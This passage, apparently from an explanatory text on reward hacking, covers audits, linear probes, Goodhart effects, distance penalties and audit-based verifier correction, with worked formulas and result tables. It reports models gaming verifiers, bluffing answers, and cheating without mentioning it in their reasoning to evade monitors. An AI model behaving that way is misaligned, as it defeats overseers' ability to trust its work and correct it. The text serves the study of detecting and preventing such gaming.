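Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Two worlds can have the same model, questions and verifier, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates and produces identical logs. An alarm that uses only the log must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither. More detailed logging doesn't help, because training produces no information about whether the accepted answers are right.

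The proof covers only methods that know nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions. Someone who reads the answers and understands the task brings in new information, and for that reason it is worth having people audit a sample. The number of answers they need to read depends on how common the fault is:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share with the fault)ⁿ

If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, reading 60 random ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, reading 60 gives a 6% chance, and the designer would have to read about 3,000 to reach 95%. Small random audits therefore catch common tricks but usually miss rare ones. Audits of any size also miss whatever the auditors can't see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

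Reading a model's reasoning can reveal why it did something, which a score can't. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and it kept doing so. OpenAI's auditors found signs in GPT-5.2's reasoning that it remembered a solution. These individual cases don't show how often a reader would miss gaming. A model may also game a test without writing anything about it.

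Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the right verdict from the model's internal numbers. On one set of logic puzzles, the probe still found the right verdict after the model had learned to bluff, so the model had kept the information even though its answers no longer reflected it. However, the model was small and the right verdicts were easy to calculate. Fitting a probe also requires some correctly labelled examples.

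### When a check joins the reward

When a hidden test reveals a problem, the designer can add that test to the reward. This often improves the reward, but the test no longer provides an independent check. The model now trains to pass it, so a rising pass rate may mean better programs or a new trick that satisfies both the original tests and the added one. Skalse and colleagues relate the general pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to produce unwanted results.

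Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger, more robust reward model in place of the true reward. The larger model was useful for detecting gaming as long as it was used only for evaluation. Training on the small model lowered the language model's score on the larger one from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that with enough training a policy could game that model too.

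Models can also game rewards that depend on their reasoning. If the reward penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. A 2025 paper that Moya and colleagues cite refers to this risk in its title, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*.

A measure can lose some of its independence without being part of the reward. In the programming example, the designer chose step 300 because it had the highest score on the hidden tests, so part of its 48% score may be luck. A designer who uses one hidden test to compare 80 rewards, or revises a reward after each look at the results, gradually fits the reward to that test. The final score should come from problems that were not used for any of those choices.

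One response is to withhold some measures from training. The designer divides the hidden problems into several sets, uses one to decide when to stop training, and keeps another for a final test. When a set has served its purpose or must be added to the reward, the designer replaces it with a new one. Withholding a measure gives up a signal that might have improved training. Moya and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues, and Çağatan and Zhao all kept a measure of true success out of ordinary training, but none of them tested how often a designer can consult such a measure before it becomes misleading.

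The designer can also rotate the criteria, as Rubric Dropout does, so that exploiting any single criterion earns less reward. But every rotated criterion eventually enters the reward, so the designer also needs a separate criterion that never does.

### Staying close to known behaviour

The designer can also limit how far training moves the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward must improve if the proxy improves enough without the policy straying too far from the base policy:

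true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · D))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its reward. D is the distance between the policies, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy does each thing by how often the base policy does it, averaging these ratios over everything the new policy does, and subtracting 1. If everything the new policy does is twice as common as under the base policy, D is 1.

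With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a distance of 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the distance is 4, the lower bound falls to (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.375, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Ordinary drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so a policy that does so is at a very large distance from their behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a penalty on this distance and on several others. The table shows their true rewards, where higher is better, with the best version of the penalty for each task:

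| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with distance penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

In all four tasks, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better than the base policy. On traffic and glucose, the policy trained with the penalty came close to one trained on the true reward, but on the pandemic task it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

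The choice of distance measure also matters. Language model developers usually penalise differences in the choice of each word. When Laidlaw and colleagues applied a similar penalty to individual insulin doses, the policy did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses add up to very different glucose levels. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reaches worked better.

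The table shows the best penalty weight for each method, but choosing it that way requires the true reward. The formula suggests a weight, but it depends on the correlation r, which a designer can estimate only by judging some of the base policy's behaviour directly. The method also needs a base policy that behaves well. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the starting model already gave many wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and a model that stayed close to it would have kept giving them.

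### Correcting the verifier from audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training itself. An auditor marks some of the accepted answers as right or wrong. The method then calculates which change to the model would make the audited wrong answers less likely. That change alone could also make right answers less likely, as happened at first in one of their tests, so the method removes the part of it that would alter how fast the verifier's acceptance rate grows.

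Suppose an ordinary update would raise the acceptance rate by 1 point, 0.6 from wrong answers and 0.4 from right ones. If the correction reduces the wrong-answer contribution by 0.75 without changing the total, the right-answer contribution must increase by 0.75. Accepted wrong answers then fall by 0.15 points, and accepted right answers rise by 1.15.

The correction had a large effect on the digit task:

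| Training | Right answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| Verifier, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Verifier, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, probably because there was one main trick to find and any sample would contain it. A model that cheats in many rare ways would be harder to correct. Moya and colleagues' guarantee assumes that audits cover every wrong answer the verifier accepts, that the verifier never rejects right answers and that training follows an idealised smooth path. Real verifiers do reject right answers, as the broken programming tests described earlier did. Moya and colleagues also warn that inaccurate audits can weaken the correction.

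Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would also take a person more than 2,000 hours if a training run produced 100,000 of them and each took five minutes to audit. A designer would probably give most of that work to a slower program or a stronger model. That auditor then affects the training and can be gamed too, so people still need to read a separate sample of answers whose marks are never used in training.
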